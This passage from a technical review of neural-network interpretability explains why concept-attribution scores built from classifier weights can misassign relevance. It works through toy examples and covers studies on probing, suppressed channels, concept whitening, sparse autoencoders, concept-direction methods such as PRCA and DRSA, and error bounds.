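| Concept Relevance Propagation | Each channel is one concept | Use of the channel; people supply the name |
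| SemanticLens | The images that activate it most share one meaning | Use of the neuron; the label describes encoding |
| WWW | A few labels with similar scores cover its meaning | Size of its use, without the sign; the labels describe encoding |
| Linguistic correlation analysis | A larger probe weight means that it carries more of the concept | Encoding |
| HINT | It matters to a concept if it helps other neurons identify it | Encoding |
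| Choose Your Neuron | Its importance for a class is a weighted sum of the class's attributes | Use by a class; the link to attributes comes from class descriptions |
| CE-FAM | It can serve several concepts, and a concept predictor's gradient shows which | Use of a group of channels; the choice of channels reflects encoding |
| NEAT | It belongs to a concept if turning it off affects the concept | Effect on the concept, not on a chosen prediction |

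## When classifier weights credit the wrong concept

Suppose we could remove the stripes from a photograph of a zebra and leave everything else unchanged. The fall in the "zebra" logit would be the effect of the stripes. A score of the form I_c = Σ_i m_ci r_i estimates this effect without editing the photograph. It gives the right answer under four conditions:

1. The relevance that a concept receives from a neuron is the part of the neuron's effect that comes from that concept.
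2. A neuron's weight in the concept classifier reflects how strongly the neuron carries the concept.
3. The network uses the information that the classifier reads.
4. The neurons' effects on the output add up.

Let a_i′ be the value that neuron i would take without the stripes. If the neurons' effects are additive, the effect of the stripes is the total fall in the logit as each neuron moves from a_i to a_i′. The score is therefore exact if m_ci r_i equals neuron i's part of that fall for every neuron. Researchers don't observe a_i′, so they use the classifier's weights to estimate m_ci.

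Redundant neurons violate the fourth condition whatever the weights are. Two small examples show that scores can also be wrong when the output is a plain sum and every classifier is perfect.

### Neurons that mix two concepts

Let s be the amount of stripes in a photograph and g the amount of grass. Neuron 1 has the activation s + g and neuron 2 has the activation s − g. The output is their sum, 2s, so grass has no effect on it.

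Two linear classifiers can recover the concepts without error. The "stripes" classifier has weights of 0.5 and 0.5 because s is half the sum of the activations, and the "grass" classifier has weights of 0.5 and −0.5 because g is half their difference. All four weights have the same absolute value, so each concept gets credit for half of each neuron.

With s = 1 and g = 0.5, the activations are 1.5 and 0.5, and the relevances are the same. Stripes and grass each receive a score of 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, but their true effects are 2 and 0. The scores add up to the output of 2, so checking the total would not expose the error.

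Both neurons carry information about grass and affect the output, but this doesn't mean that grass affects the output, because it raises one neuron by as much as it lowers the other. The grass score equals s, the amount of stripes, for any values of s and g, so it doesn't depend on the amount of grass. If the photograph contained no grass, both relevances would be 1 and the grass score would still be 1.

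Both neurons here are polysemantic, and a more accurate classifier would not help, since these classifiers are already perfect.

### Weights that cancel noise

A classifier can also give a large weight to a neuron whose activation doesn't depend on the concept. Suppose neuron 1 has the activation s + n, where s is the concept signal and n is the brightness of the photograph. Neuron 2 has the activation n, and the network's output equals the activation of neuron 2. To recover s, the classifier must subtract neuron 2 from neuron 1, so its weights are 1 and −1.

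With s = 1 and n = 2, the activations are 3 and 2. The relevances are 0 and 2, because the output ignores neuron 1. Multiplying the relevances by the absolute weights gives stripes a score of 2, even though the output is n, which stripes don't affect. The classifier gives neuron 2 weight because it removes the brightness from neuron 1.

In this example, a less accurate classifier that used only neuron 1 would confuse bright photographs with striped ones, but it would correctly give stripes a score of 0. So tuning a classifier for accuracy doesn't necessarily make its weights better suited to dividing relevance.

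Keeping the signs of the weights doesn't solve either problem:

| Example and concept | True effect | Absolute weights | Signed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed neurons, stripes | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed neurons, grass | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Noise cancelling, stripes | 0 | 2 | −2 |

Correcting these scores requires knowing how each concept changes the activations, which the classifier's weights alone don't show.

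### Good probes with bad rankings

In a real network nobody knows s, g and n, so researchers need another way to tell whether a probe's weights point to the right neurons. The usual test is to train a probe on only the top-ranked neurons and measure its accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov argue that this test doesn't separate the quality of the ranking from the quality of the probe.

Their experiments covered 156 settings in multilingual BERT, each a combination of one of nine languages, one of 13 grammatical attributes and layer 2, 7 or 12. They compared three rankings:

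- Linear ranks neurons by the average absolute weight that a linear probe gives them.
- Gaussian starts from a probe that assumes normally distributed activations, and at each step adds the neuron that most improves it.
- Probeless ranks neurons by Σ|q(z) − q(z′)|, where q(z) is a neuron's mean activation on words with the label z and the sum runs over all pairs of labels.

They then used each ranking with both the linear and the Gaussian probe. They also tried a random order and the reverse of every ranking, which puts the supposedly least useful neurons first.

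In almost half of the settings, every ranking led to better accuracy than the random order, which did better than every reversed ranking, as expected. In the other settings, one probe with a random or even a reversed ranking was more accurate than the other probe with its best ranking.

The Gaussian probe outperformed the linear probe in some settings, including most of the part-of-speech ones. It was probably memorising words, because it was less selective than the linear probe once it had enough neurons. In other settings the linear probe did better because few or none of the informative neurons had normally distributed activations. The Gaussian probe was sometimes less accurate there than always guessing the most common label.

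With few neurons, the linear probe was more accurate when it used the Gaussian ranking than when it used the ranking from its own weights. The neurons with the largest weights were not the most useful even for the probe that assigned them, which is a reason not to read weights as shares.

Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) show in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* that even randomly chosen neurons can score well on the accuracy test. They trained linear classifiers to predict parts of speech from small sets of BERT neurons. Average accuracy was 81% with 30 random neurons and 92% with 100. It was 98% with the 100 neurons that had the largest weights in an L2 probe, and 96% with the 100 that Probeless ranked highest. The test may also favour the L2 ranking, because both use a linear classifier.

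Fan and colleagues propose agreement between methods as an alternative test. For each of six methods, they measured the average overlap between its top neurons and those of the other five, on a scale from 0 to 1. Probeless scored highest at 0.269, the Gaussian method scored 0.086 and a random selection 0.021. Agreement makes it less likely that a neuron's rank is due to a quirk of one method, but several methods can have the same flaw. In the brightness example, an L1 and an L2 classifier would both tend to give neuron 2 a large weight. None of the six methods uses the network's output, so their agreement can't show that the network uses a neuron.

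### Neurons that the network uses

The shifts that Antverg and Belinkov applied to top-ranked neurons test a ranking without any probe. To turn a word with the label z into one with the label z′, they added

α_i (q_i(z′) − q_i(z))

to the activation of each selected neuron i. The factor α_i fell from 8 for the highest-ranked neuron to 0 for the lowest.

These are the rates at which the shifts changed only the intended attribute in layer 12, with the number of neurons at which each rate levelled off in brackets:

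| Attribute | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |
| French number | 7% (110) | 11% (150) | 33% (120) |

Probeless was best in most settings, but it usually did worse than the other two when judged by a probe's accuracy. The ranking that looks best therefore depends on whether the test measures the information a network encodes or the information it uses.

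The brightness example suggests one reason Probeless did well. If brightness is unrelated to stripes, neuron 2 has the same mean on striped and plain photographs, and Probeless would rank it last despite its large weight in the classifier. Probeless would not help with the mixed neurons, because grass changes the means of both by the same amount.

The comparison also gives Probeless an advantage, because the size of each shift depends on the difference in means, which Probeless also uses to rank neurons. Its top neurons therefore tend to move the furthest, and some of its lead may come from larger changes rather than a better ranking. In XLM-R, a second multilingual model, Probeless did about as well as the linear ranking overall and much worse in some settings. For English tense in layer 7, for example, Probeless reached 9% and the linear ranking reached 34%.

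Even a successful shift affected more than its target. When the researchers shifted 50 neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2, 49% of the predicted words were wrong, 37% in the intended way and 12% because they had lost their stem or changed in some other respect. This suggests that some of the neurons also served other purposes. A rule that assigned all of their relevance to gender would overstate gender's importance.

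Setting the same 50 neurons to zero had almost no effect, with an error rate of 1% and no successful changes of gender. When Antverg and Belinkov zeroed 600 to 700 of the 768 neurons, the model mostly predicted punctuation. In some settings, zeroing the lowest-ranked neurons even worked better than zeroing the highest-ranked ones. If r_i came from zeroing neurons in such a layer, it would contain little information about grammar, even with a good classifier and the right shares.

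### Neurons that respond to a missing concept

The concepts discussed so far all act by being present, but a neuron can also encode a concept's absence. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) defines such a neuron as one whose activation falls when the concept is added to an input. A neuron can behave this way if it has a negative connection from a detector of the concept and a source of positive input, such as a constant or another concept.

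A weight-based score can get such a neuron backwards. Suppose a network classifies photographs of skin lesions, and p is 1 if a photograph contains a colourful patch and 0 otherwise. One neuron's activation is 1 − p, and the "malignant" logit equals this activation. A classifier for "patch" gives the neuron a negative weight, say −1.

In a photograph without a patch, the neuron's relevance is 1, so absolute weights give "patch" a score of 1. In a photograph with a patch, the neuron's activation is 0, so its relevance and the score are both 0. The patch therefore looks important only in photographs that lack one, although it lowers the logit from 1 to 0 wherever it appears. Using the signed weight changes the first score to −1 and leaves the second at 0. Replacing the activation with its mean works better. If half of the photographs contain a patch, the mean is 0.5, and the relevance is −0.5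 with a patch and 0.5 without.

Hesse and colleagues looked for neurons like this in networks trained on ImageNet. For each channel in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images that activated it most strongly. They pasted a small square into a corner of each image, taken either at random or from the image regions that activated the channel least. In VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 with no square, 2.68 with a random one and 0.94 with a least-activating one. In ResNet-50, the values were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. The difference between the two kinds of square was statistically significant for all 512 channels in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in a vision transformer.

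This is good evidence that image patterns commonly suppress channels, and that the suppression carries over from one image to another. It is weaker evidence that most channels encode the absence of something people could name. Hesse and colleagues searched the whole validation set for the squares that activated each channel least, so they were very likely to find some that lowered its activation. In their ResNet-50 examples, features of one dog breed suppressed a channel that responded to features of a similar breed, as with Border collies and Leonbergers. But they picked the three clearest of eight squares by hand, and the full sets could contain other concepts.

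Suppressed channels also cause problems for automatic labels. WWW and SemanticLens name a neuron after the images that activate it most, and those images lack the suppressing concept. Hesse and colleagues recommend also looking at the inputs with the lowest activation, measured before ReLU sets negative values to zero. Another option is to explain a class's logit on images of other classes, where the suppressing concept can appear and receive a negative score.

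Their experiment with skin lesions shows that ignoring a concept's absence can leave a bias in place. They put a colourful patch into every benign training image and no malignant ones. The network then recognised 99% of malignant lesions without a patch and none of those with one. A common remedy is to train the network with a penalty on the patch's contribution to the "benign" logit. This raised accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch to only 17%, because the network could still treat a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. When the researchers also penalised the patch's contribution to the "malignant" logit, accuracy rose to 43%.

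The penalty greatly reduced the network's bias but did not remove it, since the network still recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch and 43% of those with one. Hesse and colleagues conclude that their method removes the bias because the network's accuracy on images without patches was 81%, the same as for a network trained without the bias.

### Training one axis per concept

One way to avoid mixed neurons is to train the network so that each concept has its own. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* does this by replacing a normalisation layer with a module that works in two steps:

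1. Subtract the mean from the activations and multiply them by a matrix W with WᵀW = Σ⁻¹, where Σ is their covariance matrix. The results are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1.
2. Rotate the results so that images of the first concept have the highest possible average on the first axis, images of the second concept on the second axis, and so on.

The rotation keeps the axes uncorrelated, so the module can match them to concepts without undoing the first step. Training alternates between the network's main task and the rotation, updating the rotation once every 20 batches with separate images of the concepts. A pretrained network needs only one more pass through its training data, and its accuracy hardly changes. ResNet18's accuracy at recognising scenes, for example, fell from 54.5% to 53.9%.

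The method's importance score, which is the change in the loss after shuffling one concept's values, would then be right in both two-neuron examples if the two quantities are uncorrelated. Stripes and grass would lie on separate axes and the output would depend only on the stripes axis, so shuffling the grass axis would leave the loss unchanged. In the brightness example, shuffling the stripes axis would also leave the loss unchanged.

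The module also separated concepts in a real network. The researchers divided the similarity of activations between images of different concepts by the similarity between images of the same concept. For seven concepts in ResNet18, this ratio averaged 0.94 in the ordinary network and 0.35 with concept whitening. Training an ordinary network to recognise each concept from its own neuron lowered the ratio only to 0.85. Accurate concept neurons can therefore still share much of their information, the same problem that perfect classifiers had with the mixed neurons.

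Unlike the other scores, this method describes the retrained network rather than the original. So it may not explain why a hospital's existing network made a prediction, because the retrained network may rely on different concepts even if it is equally accurate. An axis can also represent something other than the concept it is named after. When the researchers put the module in the second layer, the images highest on the "airplane" axis mostly showed white or grey objects on a blue background, so shuffling that axis would measure the importance of those colours. The module also forces every pair of axes to be uncorrelated, which the researchers admit may be too strict for concepts such as "airplane" and "sky".

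### Learned features instead of neurons

A sparse autoencoder leaves the network unchanged and replaces its neurons with a larger set of learned features. It computes the features from a layer's activations as

f = ReLU(W_enc(a − b) + b′),

and reconstructs the activations from them. Training keeps the reconstruction close to the original while letting only a few features be active at once. A transcoder is similar, but its features reproduce what a layer does to its input instead of the layer's activations.

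In the mixed example, an autoencoder could learn one feature for stripes and one for grass. Removing the grass feature would lower neuron 1 and raise neuron 2 by the same amount, so grass would correctly have a relevance of 0. But the autoencoder is trained without reference to stripes or grass, so it may not learn these features. It may split one concept among several features, or a general feature may stay inactive on cases that a more specific one covers. The reconstruction is also imperfect, and the relevance of whatever it leaves out isn't assigned to any concept.

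Recent work on language models challenges the argument for learned features, which is that neurons are too mixed to be useful units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of units that could make Llama 3.1 8B choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They ranked the units by attribution, kept the top ones and replaced the rest with their means. They measured how much of the difference between the two verbs' logits remained.

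The result depended on which numbers the researchers counted as neurons. Each transformer block contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which expands a token's representation into a longer list of activations and then compresses it again. When the researchers used the activations inside the MLP, they needed about a hundredth as many units as when they used its outputs. With an attribution method related to LRP, about 200 of these inner neurons reproduced the model's choice almost perfectly, matching sparse autoencoder features.

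Arora and colleagues suggest that individual inner neurons have a special role because a nonlinear function acts on each of their activations separately. No such function acts on the outputs. The 768 neurons that Antverg and Belinkov studied in BERT are the outputs of whole blocks, so their results may overstate how mixed the inner neurons are.

Even a small set of neurons can include mixed ones. In the stripes and grass example, two neurons reproduce the output perfectly, but the weights still give grass half of the credit. A second experiment gives more direct evidence by linking neurons to concepts through their effects, without relying on classifier weights. A chat version of Llama answered questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The researchers traced the answer to 257 neurons and sorted 23 of them by hand into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a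 capital". For five of the six groups, all except "state", scaling the activations changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted the group's label. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 questions. However, this evidence covers only a few neurons with especially clear descriptions.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that many learned features are copies of neurons. They counted a transcoder feature as a "neuron feature" if its input and output weights both closely matched those of one neuron. Across 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features were a small part of the dictionary but accounted for around half of the feature activations in late layers. They were much rarer in early layers.

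Neuron features were also far more stable. In a transcoder with about a million features, 10,500 of the 11,500 neuron features had a close match in a second training run, compared with only about 11,500 of all the other features, or roughly 1%. If a concept score relies on one of the unstable features, retraining the transcoder could change the score even though the network is the same. By these figures, about half of the recurring features in that transcoder were not neuron features, although Shabalin and Piotrowski claim that only neuron features recur.

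Neither neurons nor transcoders are better at everything. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest neurons in a layer and added a small trained correction. The model then matched the original's predictions more closely than a transcoder did, but it reconstructed the layer's output less accurately. They also cite a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary logistic regression across 113 classification tasks. They extended this test to compare neurons with eight transcoders, and the neurons did at least as well in every model.

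Learned features were much better than neurons for very specific concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the neuron and the transcoder feature that best detected each phrase. The neurons reached an average AUC of 0.988. But in the text that activated each unit most strongly, the transcoder feature responded to the right phrase 75.6% of the time, and the neuron almost never did. A neuron can help detect a phrase very accurately and still respond mainly to other things, so a high AUC would not justify assigning the neuron's relevance to the phrase.

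How mixed a neuron looks also depends on how active it is. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked only at the strongest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but over the full range of activations they were clearly harder. It is therefore safer to assign a neuron's relevance to a single concept on inputs where the neuron is near its maximum activation. Learned features work better than neurons for moderate activations, early layers and narrow concepts. Both studies cover only language models, and neither tests whether replacing neurons with features makes concept scores more accurate.

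## Splitting activations into concept directions before assigning relevance

The scores in both two-neuron examples were wrong because classifier weights don't show how a concept changes the neurons. If we know those changes, we can split each neuron's activation into one part per concept and divide its relevance in the same proportions.

Let u_jk be the amount by which neuron j's activation rises when concept k becomes one unit stronger. These amounts, listed for all the neurons in a layer, are the concept's direction. If h_k is the strength of concept k in a photograph, each activation is a sum of parts:

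a_j = Σ_k h_k u_jk.

In the brightness example, neuron 1 had an activation of 3, of which 1 came from stripes and 2 from brightness.

### Passing relevance from neurons to concepts

Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues turn this split into a mapping rule in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*. They insert a virtual layer that converts the activations into concept strengths and then back into the same activations. The network's output doesn't change, but the concept strengths now form a layer of their own. LRP, which divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to the contributions it receives, can then pass the relevances R_j down to the concepts:

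R_k = Σ_j (h_k u_jk / a_j) R_j.

The fraction in brackets is concept k's part of neuron j's activation, and it replaces the share m_ci that earlier rules took from classifier weights. For each neuron, the parts add up to a_j, so the fractions add up to 1. The total is therefore conserved:

Σ_k R_k = Σ_j (Σ_k h_k u_jk / a_j) R_j = Σ_j R_j.

These fractions vary from input to input. A concept that is absent has a strength of zero and receives no relevance, whereas the fixed shares in the zebra example gave stripes 0.8 points even in a photograph without stripes. A fraction can also be negative, or larger than 1 if another concept changes the same neuron's activation in the opposite direction.

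If we write c_j for R_j / a_j, the rule becomes R_k = h_k Σ_j u_jk c_j. A concept's score is its strength multiplied by the output's response to a step along the concept's direction. For gradient times activation, c_j is the gradient. For integrated gradients that start from zero, it is the average gradient along the path. Shapley values don't have this form, so Chormai and colleagues first compute the neurons' Shapley values and apply the rule to those. A researcher can treat relevances from single ablations in the same way.

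The rule requires any neuron with zero activation to have zero relevance, because the fraction is undefined for such a neuron and it drops out of the sum. Relevances from zero ablation meet this condition, but those from mean ablation do not, because a neuron whose activation is 0 on this input and 5 on average can have a large relevance. For mean ablation, we can instead split the activation minus its mean into concept directions.

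### The two examples again

In the mixed example, stripes raise both neurons equally, so their direction is (1, 1). Grass raises neuron 1 and lowers neuron 2, so its direction is (1, −1). The relevances are 1.5 for stripes and 0.5 for grass. In the brightness example, stripes affect only neuron 1 and brightness affects both, so their directions are (1, 0) and (1, 1). The relevances are 0 for stripes and 2 for brightness.

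| Example and concept | Strength | Parts of the activations | Relevance through neuron 1 | Relevance through neuron 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed neurons, stripes | 1 | 1 of 1.5; 1 of 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Mixed neurons, grass | 0.5 | 0.5 of 1.5; −0.5 of 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Noise cancelling, stripes | 1 | 1 of 3; 0 of 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise cancelling, brightness | 2 | 2 of 3; 2 of 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

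All four scores now equal the true effects. Grass gets zero because the 0.5 it gains through neuron 1 cancels the 0.5 it loses through neuron 2, just as its effects cancel in the network.

Inactive neurons can still cause errors. If stripes and grass are both 1 in the mixed example, neurons 1 and 2 have activations of 2 and 0. Neuron 2 adds nothing to the sum, so stripes and grass each get half of neuron 1's relevance of 2, although their true effects are still 2 and 0. Using the gradient for c_j avoids this, because neuron 2 has a gradient of 1 even when its activation is zero. Stripes then get 1 × (1 + 1) = 2 and grass gets 1 × (1 − 1) = 0.

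The rule also treats a neuron's relevance as proportional to its activation, which fails when the layers above are nonlinear. Suppose a neuron's activation a is 1.5, with 1 from stripes and 0.5 from grass, and the output is max(a − 1, 0) = 0.5. The rule gives stripes 0.33 and grass 0.17, but removing either concept reduces the output to 0, so each has an effect of 0.5. Knowing the right directions solves the problem of dividing relevance among concepts, but the concepts' effects can still fail to add up to the output, as they do here, where they sum to 1.

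### From classifier weights to directions

If everything that changes the neurons has a classifier, the classifiers' weights are enough to compute the directions. In the brightness example, the weights are (1, −1) for stripes and (0, 1) for brightness. Inverting the matrix with these rows gives a matrix whose columns, (1, 0) and (1, 1), are the correct directions. Chormai and colleagues use a version of this calculation, with a pseudo-inverse, for concepts whose directions are not at right angles, and put whatever the concepts cannot account for into a remainder.

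In practice, nobody has a classifier for every concept. With only the "stripes" classifier, the same calculation gives stripes a direction of (0.5, −0.5) and a score of −0.5.

Neuroscientists who decode brain activity faced the same problem. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes forward models, which describe how a signal produces the measurements, from backward models, which recover the signal from the measurements. A classifier is a backward model, so a large weight on an electrode doesn't mean the electrode picks up the signal.

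In one example, a classifier tells two experimental conditions apart using two channels, only one of which differs between the conditions. The best linear classifier gives twice as much weight to the other channel, which only cancels noise. This classifier's score has a correlation of 0.92 with the condition, compared with 0.83 for the informative channel alone, so the misleading weight improves the classification.

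Haufe and colleagues convert the weights of a backward model into the directions of a forward model. For a single concept, the formula is

u = Σ_a w / var(w · a),

where Σ_a is the covariance matrix of the activations and w · a is the classifier's score. Each entry of u is the covariance between one neuron and the score, divided by the variance of the score. A neuron that only cancels noise doesn't vary with the cleaned-up score, so its entry is zero.

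For example, suppose stripes and brightness vary independently, each with a variance of 1. Neuron 1 then has a variance of 2, neuron 2 has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. Multiplying the covariance matrix by the weights (1, −1) gives 2 − 1 = 1 for neuron 1 and 1 − 1 = 0 for neuron 2. Dividing by the score's variance, which is 1, gives the correct direction, (1, 0).

The conversion rests on three assumptions:

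- The concept changes the activations linearly, so that one direction fits every input.
- The concept's strength is uncorrelated with everything else that varies in the layer. If striped photographs also tend to be bright, part of the effect of brightness ends up in the direction for stripes.
- The classifier's score follows the concept and nothing else. A cruder classifier that used only neuron 1 would have weights of (1, 0), and the conversion would give (1, 0.5), which wrongly includes neuron 2.

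After the conversion, the more accurate "stripes" classifier gives the better score, whereas the cruder one did earlier, when weights served directly as shares.

The signs of the entries matter too. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses only the absolute values of converted weights, because arbitrary factors such as the choice of class labels can affect their signs. That is reasonable for locating brain activity but doesn't work for concept scores. In the mixed example, taking absolute values would turn the direction for grass from (1, −1) into (1, 1), which is the direction for stripes.

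Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) apply the idea to concept activation vectors in *Navigating Neural Space*. Instead of training a classifier, they compute the covariance between each neuron's activation and the concept labels. When the only labels are "present" and "absent", the resulting vector points in the same direction as the difference between the two groups' mean activations. The Probeless neuron ranking, which was effective for changing a language model's predictions, uses the same differences in means.

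TCAV takes the dot product of the output's gradient and the concept's vector, so the choice of vector affects its result. In the brightness example, the gradient is (0, 1) for every photograph. With the classifier weights (1, −1), the product is −1, so stripes always appear to lower the output. With the direction (1, 0), the product is 0, which is correct because stripes don't affect the output.

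Pahde and colleagues compared the two kinds of vector in real networks using concepts that they could add and remove. They put timestamps on 1% of the melanoma images in a skin-lesion dataset, brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group, and generated images of artificial birds whose class depended on a single body part. For pairs of images with and without the concept, they measured the cosine similarity between each concept vector and the change in activations. The covariance-based vectors matched this change significantly better than the weights of a support vector machine in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on all three datasets, although the weights were better at separating images with the concept from those without it.

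Part of this advantage comes from the comparison itself, because the actual change is also a difference in activations. If the two groups of images are otherwise alike, the difference between their mean activations estimates the average change. The experiment still shows that the gap between weights and directions is common in image networks, not only in toy examples. Rescaling the activations before training brought the weights closer to the actual change, but not as close as the covariance-based vectors.

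### Finding directions without labels

A researcher who has no concept labels can look for directions in the activations themselves. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, by Fel, Boutin and colleagues, shows that several methods for doing this solve the same problem. Let A be a table of activations with one row per image. The methods look for a table of strengths H and a table of directions U that make

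‖A − H Uᵀ‖²

as small as possible, and they differ in the constraints they put on H and U. K-means clustering assigns each row of A to a single concept. Principal component analysis (PCA) requires directions at right angles to one another. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers in either table. Sparse autoencoders limit how many strengths can be active at once.

Fel and colleagues compared K-means, PCA and NMF on the second-to-last layer of three image networks, using 16,000 images for each of ten classes. These are the results for ResNet50. "Instability" measures how much the directions change when the method runs on different subsets of the images.

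| Method | Reconstruction error | Share of strengths at zero | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

PCA reconstructs the activations best, as expected from theory, but its directions are the least stable. It can also miss a concept that hardly varies, such as a dog's head in a set of dog photographs. Fel and colleagues favour NMF as a compromise, partly because people find its concepts easier to interpret. But NMF's directions have no negative entries, so it cannot represent a concept that lowers a neuron's activation, such as grass in the mixed example.

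None of these methods uses the network's output to choose directions, so the directions may describe variation that doesn't affect the output. Chormai and colleagues therefore search for directions with high relevance. Their principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) finds the direction u of length 1 that maximises the average of (u · a)(u · c), where c is again the list of ratios R_j / a_j. The solution is the leading eigenvector of the average of acᵀ + caᵀ. Replacing c with a gives PCA without centring. A second method, disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), divides the whole layer into several subspaces, each with many directions. It starts from a random rotation and adjusts it so that every subspace is highly relevant on at least some images.

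To test the directions, the researchers passed each one's relevance down to the pixels and removed image patches in order of relevance. A better explanation makes the class score fall faster, which leaves a smaller area under the score curve. On 50 ImageNet classes in a VGG16 network with LRP, the area was 5.36 for the single PRCA direction, 7.92 for PCA and 9.28 for a random direction. The whole layer scored 5.97, perhaps because it includes signals that count against the class, which the PRCA direction leaves out.

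To test DRSA, they divided the layer into four subspaces and removed the most relevant patches for each one in parallel. With LRP, DRSA scored 2.81 (lower is better), subspaces built from channels with the same label 3.36, and random subspaces 4.07. With Shapley values instead, DRSA scored 2.52, but random subspaces (2.96) did better than the labelled channels (3.30). Random subspaces conserve the total relevance as exactly as DRSA subspaces do, so only the patch test distinguishes them.

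Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, also treat a concept as a subspace, but they let its size vary and don't require different concepts to be at right angles. Their method works on the last layer before a linear classifier:

1. Collect the activations at individual image locations and cluster them, so that each one is a combination of a few others in its cluster.
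2. Use PCA to find the directions that span each cluster. These directions form one concept.
3. Collect everything at right angles to all the concepts into a remainder.
4. Split the activations of a new image into one part per concept, plus the remainder, and multiply each part by the output weights of the class.

The results add up to the logit without its constant term. Vielhaben and colleagues report that their method needs far fewer concepts than one-dimensional methods to account for a given part of the prediction. This comparison favours multidimensional concepts, since a ten-dimensional concept counts once but uses as many directions as ten one-dimensional concepts.

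They also call the split unique on the assumption that no two concepts overlap, but uniqueness requires the directions of all the concepts together to be linearly independent. For example, three different lines through the origin of a plane don't overlap, yet any point in the plane can be written as a sum of points on them in infinitely many ways.

### Naming the directions

A direction found without labels has no name, so researchers usually name it by looking at the images where its part of the activation is largest. But people can describe the same images in different ways. Even for "zebra", the class whose evidence DRSA separated most clearly of the 50 it was tested on, Chormai and colleagues describe the components in one place as the animal's shape, texture and surroundings, and in another as the body, the legs, the top of the body and other features. A score for "stripes" would depend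 on which description the researcher accepted.

Labels are therefore still needed, but only to test the name given to a subspace. One subspace in the network's evidence for "carton" seemed to respond to Chinese watermarks. To test this, the researchers hand-labelled 100 new photographs of cartons, 42 of which had a watermark, and used the subspace's relevance to distinguish the photographs with watermarks from those without. The AUC was 0.909, which supports the watermark name.

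They then pasted watermarks onto a quarter of the photographs from four classes that the network tends to confuse with cartons, which lowered accuracy from about 82% to 76%. To correct for this, they subtracted the "watermark" subspace's relevance from the "carton" logit. They subtracted only the amount above the subspace's average relevance for cartons, because the subspace also contained evidence unrelated to watermarks. This recovered 3.6 points of accuracy, compared with 4.8 for retraining the last layer.

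### How far the totals can be wrong

With a limited number of directions, the concept parts rarely reproduce the activations exactly, so the scores may not add up to the network's output. Kůr and colleagues prove limits on this error. In their framework, an encoder E turns the activations a into concept strengths, and a decoder D turns the strengths back into activations. As before, g is the part of the network above the layer. Each of the following errors is a root-mean-square average over a set of inputs:

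| Error | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | The activations a and the rebuilt activations D(E(a)) |
| Fidelity error | The output g(a) and the output from the rebuilt activations, g(D(E(a))) |
| Model completeness error | The output g(a) and the best prediction of it that any function can make from the concept strengths |
| Additivity error | The output from the rebuilt activations and the sum of the concept scores plus a baseline |
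| Attribution error | The output g(a) and the same sum |

The baseline is the output when all concept strengths are zero. The first guarantee is

model completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L_g × reconstruction error.

L_g is the largest factor by which g can magnify a change in the activations. If g is a weighted sum, L_g is the length of the weight vector. In the original zebra example, the output weights were 1.5, −1 and 0.5, so L_g is √3.5, or about 1.87. A reconstruction error of 0.1 can cause a fidelity error of at most 0.187 in the logit. The left-hand inequality holds because decoding the strengths and applying g is one way to predict the output from them, and the best way can't have a larger error.

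The second guarantee concerns the scores themselves:

attribution error ≤ fidelity error + additivity error.

The sum of the scores can differ from the original output because the rebuilt activations give a different output (the fidelity error) or because the scores don't add up to that new output (the additivity error). As in the linear case described earlier, the additivity error is zero if g and D together form a weighted sum plus a constant. The attribution error then equals the fidelity error, which a researcher can limit by improving the reconstruction.

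Kůr and colleagues compared these limits with the actual errors in a ResNet-50. They used four methods with linear decoders and one with a nonlinear decoder, with 5, 25 or 50 concepts. The fidelity error was about a quarter of its limit just before the final layer and about a tenth one stage earlier. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that barely affect the output, whereas L_g is based on the worst direction. For the nonlinear decoder, the limit on the attribution error was 100 to 1,000 times the actual error, which is too loose to be useful in practice.

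The limit for nonlinear cases also assumes that the gradient changes smoothly. In a ReLU network, the gradient jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off, so the limit is generally not guaranteed for scores in earlier layers.

Even an error-free total does not show that the concepts are the right ones. Randomly rotating a layer's activations and then rotating them back gives zero reconstruction error, and therefore zero fidelity error and zero model completeness error. If g is also a weighted sum, the scores add up exactly, although each "concept" is a random mixture. Kůr and colleagues note that the meaning of the concepts has to be evaluated separately.

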